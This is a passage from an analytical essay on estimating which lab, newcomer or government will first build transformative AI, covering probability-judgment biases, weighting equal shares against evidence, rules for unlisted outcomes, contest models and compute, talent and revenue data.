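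Unpacking doesn't always raise a total. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 students descriptions in which a category stood alone or came with one named example. The students gave categories alone an average probability of 56.2%. Naming a typical example left the average about the same, at 57.3%, but naming an untypical one lowered it to 44.6%. In earlier work, students had thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". So if a question describes Other as "a university or any other organisation", naming a university may well lower the total.

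In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen propose that people start by assigning a probability of 1/n to each of the n outcomes they are given, then adjust too little for what they know. Across five studies, they found that people's judgments leaned towards equal shares for whichever outcomes the question listed. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

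Rewording a question can change how many outcomes people consider, even when no candidate is added. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two outcomes, yes and no, and a starting point of 50%. "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day, and a starting point of 14%. Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that such changes moved people's answers, but their groups had only 20 to 74 people. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of those studies with 603 Americans and found weaker effects, most in the same direction.

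On the Sunday question, the median answer was about 24% with the two-way wording and 15% with the seven-way wording. When the event covered five of the seven days, for which equal shares would give 71%, the seven-way wording raised the average from 57% to 67%. This is good evidence that the wording moved answers towards the equal share, since a general tendency to give low numbers for long lists would have lowered the average. The effect remained when people had relevant information. After reading part of a recommendation letter, they gave a job candidate a median chance of 70% when the wording suggested yes or no, and 50% when it suggested ten possible winners.

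Ding and Feldman did not replicate two of the original findings. They found no reliable effect on a question about which of 30 company shares would rise most. The wording also made little difference to how many people chose a risky bet over a sure payment. With one wording 21% chose the bet, and with the other 24% did, compared with 23% and 11% in the original study. The bias in stated probabilities seems real, but it is smaller than the early studies suggested and may not carry over to decisions.

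Having money at stake doesn't seem to remove this bias either. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* reports that Camerer, Fox and two colleagues found it in laboratory markets, in markets among traders at large financial institutions and in nine years of horse-racing data. Prices in a betting market on the AI race may therefore depend a little on how its creator listed the possible answers.

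### Mixing equal shares with evidence

The usual repair is to take a weighted average of equal shares and the evidence:

p = w/n + (1 − w)q.

Here q is the probability that the evidence alone suggests for an outcome, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal shares. Statisticians use the same formula to estimate frequencies from small samples, as *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) explains. Estimates based only on a small sample can vary widely by chance, while equal shares are stable but ignore the data. An average of the two can be more accurate than either.

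Suppose a forecaster compares the labs' latest models and arrives at the hypothetical probabilities in the first column below. She gives Other 0% because the comparison includes no information about labs she hasn't listed. She then averages these probabilities with equal shares of 20%, so each outcome gets 10% plus half its first-column figure.

| Winner | Evidence alone (w = 0) | Mixed (w = 0.5) | Equal shares (w = 1) |
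|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Other | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The middle column matches the first table of the toy race, so mixing is one way to arrive at those figures. Every outcome now has a probability of at least w/n, or 10%. If Other wins, the forecaster's logarithmic loss is 2.30 after mixing, whereas it would be infinite on the evidence alone. But mixing increases her loss when the evidence turns out to be right. If A wins, she loses 1.20 instead of 0.92.

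Mixing also reduces the effect of choosing an arbitrary list. Under pure indifference, switching between a list of eight labs and a list of two countries changed China's share by 12.5 percentage points. If the evidence-based estimate for China is the same with either list, the difference falls to 6.25 points at w = 0.5 and to 1.25 points at w = 0.1. The formula also works with unequal shares, so a forecaster who thinks "Other" deserves less than a named lab can replace 1/n with figures that add up to 100%.

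The choice of w should depend on how informative the evidence is. Suppose the forecaster imagines that she has seen each of the five outcomes happen once, and then adds N real cases. Her probability for an outcome is its share of all the cases, imaginary and real, which is the mixing formula with w = 5/(5 + N). With 5 real cases w is 0.5, and with 45 it is 0.1. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* uses a model of this kind to explain why people lean towards 1/n, and why they do so more when they know less. On that account, leaning towards 1/n is fairly sensible for someone with little evidence, except that it depends on which outcomes are listed.

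There have been no earlier races to transformative AI, so nobody can count N directly. The nearest substitute is a track record on proxy questions that can be settled soon, such as which of five labs will top a ranking in a year. Suppose a method gives its favourite a 50% chance every time, but the favourites win only 35% of the time. The weight w on equal probabilities (20% for each lab) that would have corrected this solves 0.2w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.35, which gives w = 0.5. The weight should probably be higher still for transformative AI if the event is many years away, because evidence about today's labs becomes less useful over time.

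It should be lower if q comes from somebody's judgment, since that judgment probably leans towards equal shares already and mixing would count them twice. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a person's judgment as such a mixture, in order to make the judgment depend less on how the outcomes are listed. If the model is right, a forecaster can estimate her lean by answering the same question with two lists. Suppose she gives A 26% on a list of five outcomes, and 22% on a list of ten that names more of the rivals. If she gives equal shares the same weight, v, both times, the 4-point drop equals v/5 − v/10, so v is 0.4. Removing equal shares from her first answer leaves (26% − 8%) / 0.6, or 30%, as her evidence-based figure for A.

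## Leaving room for newcomers and state projects

In the toy race, equal shares gave "Other" (any winner not on the forecaster's list) a placeholder probability of 20%. The right probability depends partly on the list, since each lab she names takes some probability out of Other. With the eight real labs listed earlier, Other still includes existing companies such as Z.ai, Tencent and Microsoft, along with universities, government projects and labs not yet founded.

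### A rule for outcomes nobody has seen

A naturalist who has recorded N animals in a new region faces a similar problem if she wants to estimate the chance that the next one belongs to a species she hasn't seen, because she can't list the species she is missing. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) traces a solution to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who proposed it in 1838.

Imagine an urn that at first holds one black ball. Draw a ball at random. If it's black, put it back along with a ball of an entirely new colour. If it's coloured, put it back along with another of the same colour. Each coloured ball has a weight of 1 and the black ball has a weight of θ (theta), so a larger θ makes new colours more common. After N draws the urn holds N coloured balls, and the chance that the next draw brings a new colour is

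P(new) = θ / (θ + N).

A colour that has come up n times has a chance of n / (θ + N). Warren Ewens found the formula behind these probabilities in 1972 while working on population genetics. Zabell argues that the rule follows from a natural way of expressing ignorance about types that one can't name in advance, so it isn't arbitrary. The argument assumes that the order of the observations carries no information.

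To apply the rule to AI, treat each year as a draw and ask who had the most capable general language model at the end of it. Here is one defensible list, which counts unreleased models where outsiders have since learned of them:

| Year | Holder | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google | BERT |
| 2019 | Google | T5 |
| 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 |
| 2021 | DeepMind | Gopher |
| 2022 | OpenAI | GPT-4, not yet released |
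| 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 |
| 2024 | OpenAI | o3, not yet released |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 |
| 2026 (early December) | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Some entries are close calls, especially 2025. But for a fixed θ, the chance of a new type depends only on the number of draws and not on how many types have already turned up, as *On Bernoulli trials with unequal harmonic success probabilities* (2022) notes. Giving 2025 to OpenAI would therefore change nothing. The choice of θ matters far more, and so does the choice of a year as the unit:

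| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine yearly draws | 5% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| The same period as 36 quarterly draws | 1% | 3% | 5% | 12% |

One way to choose θ is to set the expected number of different holders equal to the number on the list. The expected number is the sum of θ/(θ + i) for i from 0 to N − 1. If Google and DeepMind count as one, the list has three holders, θ is about 1.1 and the chance of a new holder is 11%. But DeepMind led its own research in 2021, although Google owned it. Counting the two separately gives four holders, which raises θ to about 2.2 and the chance of a new holder to 19%.

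The rule fits the AI race poorly in other ways too. This year's leader usually has an advantage next year, so the draws aren't independent, as sightings of animals might be. Because the rule takes no account of order, the chance that a lab that has never led will be in front is the same for 2027 as for 2040, although newcomers will have had much longer to catch up by 2040. The 11% for a "new" holder also has to cover xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs, which have never held the frontier on this list, as well as Other. Taken at face value, the rule therefore supports a single-digit figure for Other.

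### How fast newcomers have arrived

Recent history supports a larger share, because several outsiders have reached the leading group within two or three years. Anthropic started in early 2021. It released its first Claude model in March 2023, and a year later Claude 3 Opus matched or beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, and its Grok 3 reached the top of the Arena ranking in February 2025. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, founded DeepSeek in July 2023. Eighteen months later, its R1 model nearly matched OpenAI's best released reasoning model.

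The forecasting question *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* lists the labs that seemed to be in the running on 28 April 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind counted as frontier labs, and Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would join them if they trained with about ten times more compute. The list doesn't include xAI, which was less than two months old at the time, or DeepSeek, which didn't exist yet, though both belong on most lists today.

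The three newcomers above are successes, but not every newcomer succeeds. Inflection AI, which started in 2022 and raised more than a billion dollars, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Joining the leaders is also much easier than being first. Of the three, only Anthropic has gone on to hold the lead at the end of a year.

Many more groups are now trying to build transformative AI. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs in two years, with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product. If each lab had a 0.2% chance of being first (an invented figure), their combined chance would be nearly 6%.

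Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) asks how many new labs will join the leaders within two years of their founding. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that two or more would.

An unlisted competitor has also won a smaller contest. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) offered six named labs and "Another organization", which won. The final crowd forecast gave OpenAI 29%, "Another organization" 28% and Google 17%. An equal split among the seven answers would have given "Another organization" 14%, half the crowd's figure. The crowd's logarithmic loss was 1.27, compared with 3.00 for a forecaster who had given unlisted entrants only 5%.

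This is weak evidence about transformative AI. Only 23 people took part in the forecast. The contest ran on the data-science competition site Kaggle, and its rules limited computing power and kept entries offline, so the big labs' hosted models couldn't compete. It's better evidence that forecasters should read the rules before deciding how much probability to leave for "Other".

### The case for a small share

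*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, has the most detailed forecasts for newcomers. In 2026, FutureSearch estimated when each of six well-funded new labs would first have a frontier model, defined as one in the top five of a recognised index or, if the lab releases nothing, one that reporting and independent experts credibly place at that level. It also forecast each lab's compute in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. Brackets show the 10th to 90th percentile range.

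| Lab and founder | Compute at the end of 2028 | First frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | 0.29 GW (0.06 to 1.09) | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | 0.12 GW (0.01 to 0.6) | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | 0.9 GW (0.15 to 1.8) | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | 0.16 GW (0.025 to 0.75) | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) |
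| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | 0.21 GW (0.01 to 1.15) | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | 0.028 GW (0.003 to 0.21) | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) |

OpenAI's Stargate data centres are expanding towards ten gigawatts, about eleven times the highest median in the table. The new labs' released models are also well behind. Reflection's first open-weight model, from October 2026, scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, when fifth place required 54.

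FutureSearch concludes that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence by the time any of the six has a serious model. This conclusion assumes that AI systems will soon do much of the work of improving AI, and that the labs with the best models and most compute will benefit first. FutureSearch expects superhuman capabilities around 2031. In its view, anybody who invests in a new lab is in effect betting that today's language models will level off and that the race will last at least another ten years.

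The forecasts are less decisive than that conclusion. The median date for Safe Superintelligence falls in the same year as FutureSearch's date for superhuman capabilities. Each of the six labs has at least a 10% chance of having reached the frontier by September 2030. If the six were independent, the chance that at least one had done so would be at least 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. This is only a rough guide, because a slowdown at the big labs would help all six. Even so, these numbers make "no serious model before superintelligence" look overconfident, although a place in the top five is still well short of being first.

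The main reply is that a new method could make current resources matter much less. Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that AI is now returning to an age of research (凤凰网科技, *Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026). He thought that more data and compute would still help but were unlikely to bring leaps as fundamental as those of the previous decade, and that current models generalise far worse than people do. Silver is betting on systems that learn from experience instead of human data. LeCun doesn't think language models will lead to human-level AI.

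If they're right, FutureSearch's dates measure the wrong thing for their labs. FutureSearch accepts this for AMI Labs, whose models of the physical world wouldn't appear on a ranking of text models. A method 35 times more efficient than today's would offset the gap between Safe Superintelligence's 0.29 gigawatts and a rival's 10.

But it would do so only until the rival copied the method. Researchers change jobs and publish, and big labs can test a promising idea at a scale small labs can't afford. A newcomer would have to make a large discovery and keep it secret long enough to build transformative AI with it. Safe Superintelligence may be better able than most to keep such a secret, with about 50 employees and no published research in its first two years. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company's first model might be close,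 while FutureSearch expects no launch at all. Outsiders may therefore learn late that a small lab has caught up.

So the probability that forecasters give to new labs should depend heavily on when they expect transformative AI to arrive. It should be very low if they expect it in 2028 and considerably higher if they expect it in 2040.

### State projects

A list of companies also leaves out governments. Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) has a separate forecast for each of six types of group, and in July 2025 the forecasts added up to 106%. Dividing each one by that total makes them sum to 100% and lowers the government forecast from 15% to 14.2%.

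| Type of group | Metaculus | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit | 76% | 71.7% |
| Government | 15% | 14.2% |
| Non-profit | 5% | 4.7% |
| Open-source community | 5% | 4.7% |
| University | 4% | 3.8% |
| Other | 1% | 0.9% |

This preserves the ratios between the answers, which is reasonable if forecasters overestimated every answer by the same proportion. If they mainly overestimated the unlikely answers, the probability for for-profit companies should be higher than 71.7%.

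Normalising probabilities to 100% is a mistake when more than one answer can be true. In *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, MaxR posed yes-or-no questions about AGI, and the crowd gave 89% to a for-profit corporation, 10% to a government project, 10% to a non-profit and 4% to a university, for a total of 113%. Part of the excess may be legitimate, because a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company, and if OpenAI developed AGI first, it could arguably count under both headings.

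Questions about nationalisation give figures of similar size. In December 2024, Metaculus showed a 12% chance that the first AGI would come from a nationalised organisation, based on 69 forecasters. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any American AI company or project before 2029. Its forecast was 20% in October 2025 and 23% in June 2026. On Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, the price for government control before 2030 fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April 2026 and returned to 43% two days later. Octagon AI, which tracks the market, found no news to explain the rise. The two questions about government control don't measure the chance that a state will be first, because a government could take over a lab that then loses.

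A state could become involved in several ways, and only some of them would make it the developer. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour workshop by the think tank IAPS with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They considered the first AI system that makes leading research teams' work on algorithms ten times faster, and assumed that somebody in the United States builds it by 2035. A project counted as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model. The average forecast was 34%, which the participants divided among five routes:

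| Route | Probability | Who led the research |
|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates several labs in one project | 14% | Government, if its officials direct the work |
| One private lab does the work under contract | 9% | The lab |
| A government lab does all the work | 4% | Government |
| A private lab starts and a government lab finishes | 4% | Probably government |
| The government legally compels one private lab | 3% | The lab |

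The last column credits whoever leads the research. Under that rule, 12 of the 34 percentage points go to private labs, which may well be on the forecaster's list already, and at most 22 go to a state developer. If unclear cases go to companies, as in Manifold's fixed order, the 14 points for a joint project also go to a company, leaving only 8 for a state developer.

The 34% estimate is very uncertain. The professional forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%, and the average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Three hours of discussion hardly changed anybody's estimate. IAPS had also classified 35 past American innovations in five groups, and the government-led share ranged from 23% for earlier AI systems to 78% for megaprojects. Weighting the groups equally gave 59%, so the participants thought AI was less likely to be a state project than that history suggests.

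Their main reason for expecting a state project was national security, particularly if China seemed close. Their reasons for doubting it were that AI might advance too quickly for the government to act, that officials lack expertise and prefer private development, and that Congress would be slow to fund it. Some commentators also object on principle, as in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

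Events since then mostly support the doubters. The nearest thing to an American state project is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) presents as a platform for scientific research. After a year, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. By comparison, Safe Superintelligence alone has raised about $8 billion. The mission's director said that funding limits its impact, and both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies contributing AI tools and compute. For now the government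 is relying on the leading labs' models rather than building a rival.

Governments elsewhere could also start state projects. China, for example, could bring its labs together in a central project. Britain's Sovereign AI fund owns part of Ineffable Intelligence, but owning shares doesn't make Britain the developer.

### Other in the toy race

A forecaster can now estimate the probability of "Other" from its parts. The figures below are invented and assume, as before, that transformative AI is as likely to arrive by the end of 2030 as after it. A project counts as a state project only if officials lead the research.

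| Unlisted winner | If it arrives by the end of 2030 | If it arrives later | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or small private lab | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| State project | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| University, open-source group or anybody else | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Other in total | 5.5% | 18.5% | 12% |

Until she brings in evidence that separates the four named labs, they share the remaining 88% equally:

| A | B | C | D | Other |
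|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 12% |

If a promising new lab, E, appears and she gives it 4%, most of that should come out of "Other", which already covered labs like E. Taking it equally from every category would count the same possibility twice.

The 12% she kept for outsiders could easily be 6% or 20%, but keeping too little is the worse mistake. With only 5% for outsiders and 23.75% for each named lab, her logarithmic loss would be 0.08 lower if a named lab won and 0.88 higher if an outsider did. Keeping 12% therefore gives a lower expected loss than keeping 5% if the true chance of an outsider winning is above about 8%.

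## Unequal probabilities from compute, talent and money

One reason to give the four named labs in the toy race unequal probabilities is that some have more chips, researchers and money than others. Building a model takes all three, and outsiders can estimate them before anybody has won. These inputs also change more slowly than the rankings, because a large data centre takes many months to build.

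Compute has the clearest link to progress. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A lab with twice the compute can test roughly twice as many ideas in the same time. How much that raises its chance of being first depends on how the race works, and economists have a simple model of a similar race.

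### The memoryless race

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models companies competing to make the same discovery, where only the first gets the patent. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde revised the model in 1980. Each company succeeds at a constant rate, h. If h is 8% a year, a company that hasn't yet succeeded has about an 8% chance of succeeding in the next year. Such a race is called memoryless because past effort doesn't change this chance.

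The chance that lab i hasn't succeeded by time t is e^(−h_i t). If H is the sum of all the labs' rates, the chance that nobody has succeeded by then is e^(−Ht). Lab i wins at time t if nobody has succeeded before and it succeeds at that moment. Adding up over all possible times gives its chance of being first:

P(i first) = ∫₀^∞ h_i e^(−Ht) dt = h_i / H.

Suppose labs A, B, C and D have rates of 8%, 6%, 4% and 2% a year. The total is 20%, so the average wait until one succeeds is five years, and A's chance of being first is 8/20, or 40%. If a new lab joins with a rate of 5%, the average wait falls to four years and A's chance falls to 8/25, or 32%. The other three original labs' chances also fall by a fifth.

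In Loury's model, companies pay for their research once, at the start, while in Lee and Wilde's they pay continuously until one of them wins. As a result, an extra rival makes each company spend less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's. AI labs have both kinds of cost, since they sign long contracts for data centres and pay salaries every month. Both models use the same formula for each company's chance of winning.

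The memoryless race has two implications that few forecasters would accept for AI. A head start doesn't improve a lab's chance of winning, and each lab's chance is the same whenever the race ends, so A's is 40% whether that happens in 2028 or in 2040. The forecaster who gave D a better chance in a long race than in a short one has already rejected the second implication. The model is still a reasonable way to get a first set of probabilities from inputs alone.

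### How much a larger input helps

The race turns rates into probabilities, but the forecaster also needs to turn inputs into rates. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for contests in 1980, when he was studying how interest groups compete for political favours. If x is a contestant's input, its chance of winning is

P(i wins) = x_i^r / Σ x_j^r,

where the sum covers all the contestants. This is the memoryless race again, with each lab's rate proportional to x^r. For four labs with inputs in the ratio 4:3:2:1, it gives:

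| Lab | Input | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 32.5% | 40% | 53.3% |
| B | 3 | 28.2% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 2 | 23.0% | 20% | 13.3% |
| D | 1 | 16.3% | 10% | 3.3% |

The exponent r measures how strongly a larger input raises the chance of winning. Doubling a lab's input multiplies its odds against any one rival by 2^r. Its odds double at r = 1 and quadruple at r = 2, while at r = 0.5 the lab needs four times the input to double them. At r = 0 every lab has the same chance, whatever its input. As r gets very large, the chance that the lab with the largest input wins approaches certainty.

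There is no good estimate of r for AI. Diminishing returns suggest a low value, because a large lab tries its best ideas first, its teams duplicate some of one another's work, and rivals copy what succeeds.

A high r makes more sense if the goal takes many separate breakthroughs, because luck then averages out. Suppose lab A makes breakthroughs at twice lab B's rate. If one breakthrough is enough, A wins 67% of the time. A wins 74% of the time if each lab needs two of its own, and 94% if each needs ten. In the contest formula, these figures correspond to an r of 1, 1.5 and almost 4. The calculation leaves out copying between labs, which clearly happens in AI. Without better evidence, r = 1 is a sensible default, but a forecaster should check how much her answer changes at 0.5 and 2.

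### Chips owned and chips used

Google owned the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 (90% range: 4.25 to 5.85 million), roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of Google's compute came from TPUs, which it designs itself. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, with a range of 1.9 to 2.8 million.

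A lab benefits from the compute it can use, whether or not it owns the chips, so ownership is the wrong measure for this forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last two columns below apply the contest formula to the median estimates, as if compute were the only input and these five labs were the only contenders.

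| Lab | Compute used (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Chance at r = 1 | Chance at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 36% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 30% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 17% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 12% |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 5% |

Google DeepMind used less than a third of the AI chips Google owned, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Only about 69% of Google's chips, or 3.42 million, were running, because new chips take months to install. Half of those served Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and also runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI attributes about 35% of this half to DeepMind. The other half served Google itself, where DeepMind competes for chips with advertising, search and maps, and Epoch AI attributes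 57% of it to DeepMind. Together, these shares give DeepMind 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million.

Those shares involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's overall share runs from 32% to 67%, which is enough to move DeepMind's chance at r = 1 from 18% to 36% if the other labs stay at their medians. Using the wrong measure would distort the forecast more, since counting everything that Google and Meta own would give Google 46% and OpenAI 16%.

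OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. They probably rent because of the cost of buying. Advanced chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so a million would cost tens of billions, while Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.5 billion. Renting spreads the payments over years and lets someone else finance the buildings.

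Renting also means that compute can move between rivals quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports. Moving 300,000 from xAI to Anthropic in the table would raise Anthropic's chance at r = 1 from 19% to 24% and halve xAI's to 5%. (xAI was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million, so its real share may not have fallen that far.)

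Total compute has another weakness as a predictor, because part of it goes to customers instead of research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, while Anthropic put more than half of its compute spending into research and training. Anthropic's disadvantage in research compute was therefore smaller than its disadvantage in total compute.

The estimates are also nearly a year old, and much of the gap the table shows between Anthropic and OpenAI has probably closed. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, about four fifths of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend in the whole of 2026.

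### People, money, data and automated research

Talent is harder to count. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170% in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But headcount includes sales staff and lawyers, and a few dozen researchers may matter more than everybody else. Movement between labs is better evidence. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

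Talent flows can mislead too. Meta hired aggressively in 2025, offering top researchers enormous pay and spending about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, but by the end of 2026 it still hadn't led the field. OpenAI briefly had the top model on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, despite the people it had lost. People who change jobs also take ideas with them, so a lab that keeps hiring from a rival narrows the gap without necessarily pulling ahead.

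Revenue is easier to measure. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). These figures somewhat overstate Anthropic's lead. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its share, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026).

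The bigger problem is that revenue changes quickly. You and Bye put Anthropic's annual rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025, out of $6.5 billion for the two companies together. By August 2026 it was about $65 billion out of $105 billion. Splitting probability between the two labs by revenue would have given Anthropic 15% at the first date and 62% at the second. Much of that revenue came from coding agents that were already good, so it is better evidence about last year's models than about next year's. It is also weak evidence about Google DeepMind, whose parent can pay for research out of advertising.

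Funding is a longer-term indicator. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and xAI's owner SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private share sale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, compared with $567 million for Anthropic.

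Investors are betting on profits, though, and SpaceX also has to spend money on rockets. More funding will not help much if chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at Anthropic's data-centre plans and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading labs.

Money could still become the limit if sales grow too slowly. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute. Its revenue grew by about 150% in the second quarter of 2026 and by less than 50% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that the company could struggle to pay for that compute if demand for its coding tools has nearly peaked.

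Of the five inputs, data has the weakest record at predicting which lab leads. Google has data from Search, YouTube and Gmail, and OpenAI has conversations from well over a billion weekly ChatGPT users, based on PYMNTS's figure of about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of the total. Anthropic has led the field with much less of both kinds of data. There is no public figure for how much of this material the labs can lawfully or usefully train on, and most of what people type into a chatbot or an email may teach a model very little about doing research.

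The newest input is the AI that labs use in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the figure was below one. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

Neither number measures progress, and the two aren't comparable. An agent that runs for eight hours may achieve much less than a person would in the same time, or much more. OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. Humans had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

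If AI agents improve enough, a lab could run them on spare chips as additional researchers, so a large compute fleet would partly make up for a small staff. That would be a reason to use a higher r for compute than the past record supports.

### Combining the inputs in a ranking

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* is a rare attempt to combine such inputs in a forecast. In January 2026 it predicted which lab would have the best AI at the end of the year. It ranked five labs on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of research and development (R&D). The last column below counts talent and R&D automation twice.

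| Lab | Model | Data | Compute | Talent | R&D automation | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.29 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.14 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.57 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.71 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.29 |

Google comes first in the unweighted average, but FutureSearch's forecaster chose Anthropic, with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second. He gave talent and R&D automation more weight, but didn't say how much more. He reasoned that a lab whose coding agents speed up its own research will improve faster than the rest. Anthropic passes Google if each of those two factors counts more than 1.75 times as much as each of the others. He also concluded that data matters less than people think, because Anthropic had some of the best models despite having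 the worst access to data.

The compute column looks doubtful next to Epoch AI's later estimates. FutureSearch ranked xAI second and OpenAI fourth, partly because it expected xAI's building programme to succeed and marked OpenAI down for depending on other companies' chips. Epoch AI's estimates of compute used at the end of 2025 put OpenAI first and xAI last. If Epoch AI's order is used in that column, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI tie with an unweighted average of 2.2.

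That tie arises partly because ranks ignore the size of gaps. OpenAI's 1.74 million and DeepMind's 1.58 million are one place apart, and so are Meta's 1.0 million and xAI's 0.62 million. Model quality also doesn't belong in a list of inputs, because the inputs produce it. Without it, FutureSearch's original ranks would average 2.0 for Google, 2.75 for OpenAI and 3.0 for Anthropic. A forecaster who used only inputs and weighted them equally would have chosen Google by a wide margin.

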